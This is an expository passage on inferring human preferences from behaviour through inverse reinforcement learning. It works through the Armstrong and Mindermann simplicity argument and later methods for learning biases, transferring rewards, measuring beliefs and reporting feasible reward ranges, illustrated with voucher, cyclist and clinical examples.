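Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour leaves her reward completely open. They describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$. $R$ is her reward, and $p$ is whatever process, biases included, turns that reward into her policy $\pi$. They call $p$ her planner, although it plays the part of the true behavioural rule and not of the analyst's software. Their argument runs as follows:

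1. Behaviour shows only the policy that the planner and the reward produce together.
2. For any reward, some planner turns it into that policy.
3. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the wrong pairs, because some of them are about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. The pair that people would recognise as right is more complex than those.
5. So behaviour and simplicity together don't pick out the right pair.

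The first two premises are easy to grant. A planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$ is compatible with every reward. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a reward is

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

which has no value until the analyst says how probable each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem about acting in this state of ignorance. Whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

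For the third premise, the complexity of a pair is the length of the shortest program that describes it. For example, a cyclist might always take the main road rather than the lane.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| She always does what she likes best | Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action she takes, 0 for the rest |
| She always does what she likes least | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action she takes, 0 for the rest |
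| She wants nothing | Return her actual policy, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| She would enjoy the lane more, but habit wins | Plan sensibly, with a pull towards familiar routes | Higher for the lane |

In any pair that fits her behaviour, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the first three explanations, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest pair that fits. The explanation in the last row also has an opposite, in which she hates the lane and plans to get what she hates. "Find the largest" and "find the smallest" take about the same amount of code, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its negative.

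How much "a few more lines" matters depends on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. In a contrived language, a single symbol could stand for the right pair. Moreover, a standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit of code, so a pair that is 50 bits shorter is favoured by about $10^{15}$ to one. If the right pair were the shortest, it could easily beat the first three explanations by that much. The argument against it therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise.

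Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the fourth premise but state it as a conjecture. They note that a full account of human bias needs much detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. Such details are already in the policy, so the right pair must also contain information that the policy lacks. As evidence, they say that judgements about what counts as irrational differ between cultures, and that people revise them after hearing an argument. They add that thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple recipe for inferring preferences from behaviour.

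A critic could reply that people do have goals and pursue them, so the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain her goals. That would undermine the fourth premise, but it would not rule out the mirror image. We still could not tell from the program whether she was seeking a quantity it contained or trying to avoid it and doing so badly.

### What modest assumptions can do

People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that adding a few such assumptions, which they call normative, might still be enough to infer the rest from data. Some are very modest. For example, assuming that shop vouchers are worth something to a customer rules out the mirror image in which she dislikes vouchers and keeps choosing the one she dislikes more.

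Shah and colleagues rely on two assumptions to learn a person's biases from data. The first is that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't exclude the mirror image, in which the person has the opposite rewards and plans to minimise them. The second assumption is therefore either that the analyst knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal. If some rewards are known, a neural network learns the planner from those tasks and then infers the rewards in the others. If none are known, the network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and the program then adjusts the planner and rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

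The tests used random 14-by-14 grids with twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator. The table gives the average true reward, as a share of the maximum, earned by an agent that planned for the inferred reward. It also shows how well each method predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions after the walls moved.

| Method | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% | 61.3% |
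| Assume a Boltzmann-rational one | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann's argument predicts. Without the assumption of near-optimality, the program found a planner and rewards that together predicted actions better than any other method, even on new grids, but the rewards themselves were useless. The 2.6 per cent figure warrants some caution because it is the same for all twelve demonstrators. But the other version that started from scratch, which adjusted planner and rewards in turn, did no better, at −3.9 per cent.

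As we saw earlier, when demonstrators had no random noise, the network's inaccuracy as a planner lowered the reward more than learning the biases raised it. An exact planner earned 98.1 per cent with an optimal demonstrator, against about 87 per cent for the learned planners. But the exact planner earned only 8.7 per cent with a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, and it averaged 71.9 per cent over all twelve demonstrators. An analyst who doesn't know how noisy people are may therefore do better with the learned planner.

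Shah and colleagues built most of these demonstrators to be near-optimal, so it was fair to assume that they were. Real people may be far from optimal, and a program that starts from the same assumption could then mistake a strong bias for a preference. Using known rewards is safer, but they are harder to get. An experimenter can pay people to reach a landing pad in a game, but must then assume that they plan the same way in the rest of their lives.

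### One demonstrator in several environments

Watching the same person in different circumstances narrows the set of rewards that fit, and can expose a false assumption. Suppose the voucher analyst knows that the small voucher is worth 1, but not the better voucher's value $x$, the monthly delay factor $\delta$ or the customer's consistency $\beta$. The shop can vary its offer.

| Small voucher | Better voucher | Log-odds of choosing the better one | Share who would choose it |
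|---|---|---|---|
| Today | In a month | $\beta(\delta x-1)=0$ | 50% |
| Today | Today | $\beta(x-1)=1$ | 73% |
| In a month | In a month | $\beta\delta(x-1)=0.5$ | 62% |
| Today | In two months | $\beta(\delta^2x-1)=-0.5$ | 38% |

The first offer shows only that $\delta x=1$. Adding the next two gives $\delta=0.5$, $x=2$ and $\beta=1$, all correct. The two-month offer then tests the assumption of a constant monthly factor. If the customer minds waiting but hardly cares how long, so that a two-month delay multiplies value by 0.45 instead of 0.25, she will choose the better voucher 48 per cent of the time instead of 38, and the analyst will know that the assumption is wrong. But no series of offers can rule out a customer with the opposite values and the opposite planner, because she would make the same choices every time. The calculation also assumes that the customer's choice rule stays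 the same across offers.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies which environments to use when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Its program cycles through every available environment until its estimate is reliable, then picks the most informative one. In mazes, the best choice was often one whose goals were all out of reach. A soft-optimal demonstrator wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that she has no preference among the squares she can reach.

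The researchers collected 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments that differed to varying degrees, then tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss in value was 0.24 when all the demonstrations came from a single environment, 0.20 when the program visited the ten in turn, and 0.13 when it always picked the most informative one. Part of this loss can remain however many more demonstrations come from those ten, because a new environment may depend on a combination of reward weights that none of them reveals.

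An appendix proves that an imperfect demonstrator who acts everywhere on one reward close to the true one adds an error that no amount of data removes. If the analyst's only mistake is misjudging how consistent the demonstrator is, the bound on this error grows with the square of that mistake. But the proof requires the two rewards to differ by at most $1/R$, where $R$ grows with the square of the task's length. With the settings of the experiments, $R$ is 202,000, so reward vectors of length up to 1 must agree to within about 0.000005. The result shows what form the error takes, but this condition is so strict that it guarantees little about people with ordinary biases.

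### Carrying a reward to a new environment

Often an analyst can observe behaviour in only one environment but wants to use the inferred reward in another. Rawat and Rust describe an example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate has varied so little that past data can't show what a cut would do, so economists inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and simulated other rates. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. No Danish driver had faced those rates, so the prediction depends on the behavioural model.

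Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how sampling error carries over from the observed environment to a new one. The usual method estimates the reward, then plans in the new environment as though the estimate were exact, so any error left in the first stage's equations affects the second in direct proportion. Their coupled method solves the equations for both environments together, so the estimate from the observed environment takes into account what matters for planning in the new one. This cancels the proportional effect of that error, but other sampling error from both environments remains. They compared the two methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment and report that the results agreed with the theory.

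With unlimited data, both methods give the same answer, so the coupled method can reduce statistical error but not misspecification error. That answer is right only if the demonstrator was soft-optimal and the analyst chose a suitable normalisation. With a badly normalised reward, the cyclist would still try in vain to descend after the landslide, however efficiently the reward was transferred.

### Measuring beliefs

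As Rawat and Rust explain, economists and computer scientists infer preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about the results of their actions. An analyst who doesn't know those beliefs faces the voucher problem again, with a probability in place of the delay factor. Suppose a hill road has a gate. A ride there is worth $x$ if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed, while a ride on the main road is always worth 1. If a cyclist believes that the gate is open with probability $q$ and splits her rides evenly between the roads, the analyst can infer only that $qx=1$. The gate is open 90 per cent of the time, so an analyst who assumes that the cyclist knows this infers that $x$ is about 1.11. But if the cyclist thinks it is open half the time, $x$ is 2.

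Observing more rides won't separate the cyclist's belief from her preference, but the analyst could ask her how often she thinks the gate is open. If she says between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, $x$ lies between 1.67 and 2.5. The analyst could also put up a sign with the true figure and see whether her choices change, which amounts to observing her in a second environment.

Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The behaviour alone fits a student who wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, but also one who wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. The student's own time estimate, recorded on the first day, would distinguish the two.

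Knowing a person's beliefs can also make their choice more revealing, as knowing the cyclist's impatience did in the choice between the café and the lake. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a person standing near a hole, with prizes in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, so an analyst who knows about the optimism learns which prize the person values more.

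Measuring people's beliefs replaces one assumption with two weaker ones, that people report their beliefs accurately and that they act on them. A cyclist may say "half the time" because it is a round number, or she may ride by habit without thinking about the gate. Her answer also doesn't show how she discounts the future.

### Reporting a range

When neither data nor measured beliefs settle an assumption, the analyst can report every reward that fits some plausible version of it. In the sick-leave study, the 95 per cent intervals under three discount factors together span −0.08 to 1.37, a much wider range than any single interval. In the voucher shop, delay factors between 0.4 and 0.9 give values of $x$ between 1.11 and 2.5.

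Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, get a range without any rule for how people choose. The analyst only declares, for each demonstrator $k$, a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how much value that person loses by not acting optimally. A reward $r$ is feasible if

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_k)\le\epsilon_k\quad\text{for every }k,$$

where $J_r$ is the average discounted reward per step. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set. To give the limits a definite scale, the rewards must be non-negative and add up to one.

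For a single choice between a lane and a main road, let $D$ be the reward of the lane minus that of the main road. It can be anything from −1 to 1. Someone who takes the lane with probability $p$ loses $(1-p)D$ if the lane is better and $-pD$ if the main road is, so

$$-\frac{\epsilon}{p}\le D\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-p}.$$

| Demonstrator | Share of rides on the lane | Declared limit | Feasible range of $D$ |
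|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced cyclist | 90% | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.50 |
| Newcomer | 20% | 0.20 | −1.00 to 0.25 |
| Both together | – | – | −0.06 to 0.25 |

The newcomer mostly takes the other road, but their choices still halve the upper limit of the range, because if the lane were much better, choosing the other road so often would lose more than 0.20. Kim and colleagues measure the width of a feasible set as the most that a policy optimal under the true reward could lose under any reward in the set. For this example, their general bound on the width is 0.25, while the actual width is 0.06.

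The range always includes zero, since nobody can lose anything if all actions are equally good. Kim and colleagues therefore need extra criteria to choose a useful reward from the set. The range also depends on the declared limits being correct. If $D$ is really 0.4, the newcomer loses 0.32 rather than 0.20, and the range excludes the true value with nothing in the result to show the error. Limits that are too generous keep the true value in the range but leave the range wide. Kim and colleagues prove that a set of poor demonstrators can be enough to recover the right rewards, but only if the actual losses come close to the declared limits. To set such limits, the analyst needs to know roughly how much people lose by their own standards, which is hard to judge without knowing what they want.

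An analyst may instead trust the demonstrators and suspect that the data are incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the data omit blood pressure, B seems to be the better treatment and the doctors seem to choose wrongly a quarter of the time, but they could equally be right every time.

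The method assumes that the experts are nearly optimal and estimates how much missing information would be needed to explain their actions. It first fits a soft-optimal model with one reward for everybody. It then holds this reward fixed and finds the smallest adjustment to each episode's reward that makes the recorded actions look optimal. In simulated navigation tasks, the average adjustment was 1.2 or 1.1 when one hidden fact determined the route and 2.7 when two did. The table shows the results for real treatment of low blood pressure in intensive care.

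| Information given to the model | Actions matched, shared reward | Actions matched, with adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Time and 14 clinical variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

Useful variables reduced the adjustment and weak ones hardly changed it, as expected if the adjustment measures missing information that matters for the decision. But the result is a single number for the dataset, not a range of rewards. It is meant as a minimum, so much more information could be missing from the record. Its size also depends on how random the experts' choices are assumed to be, so the 5.6 doesn't mean that five or six facts are missing.

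The improvement to about 90 per cent is weak evidence that anything is missing, because each patient's adjustment is fitted to that patient's own treatment. If two doctors would treat the same patient differently because one is mistaken, the method also attributes their disagreement to missing information.
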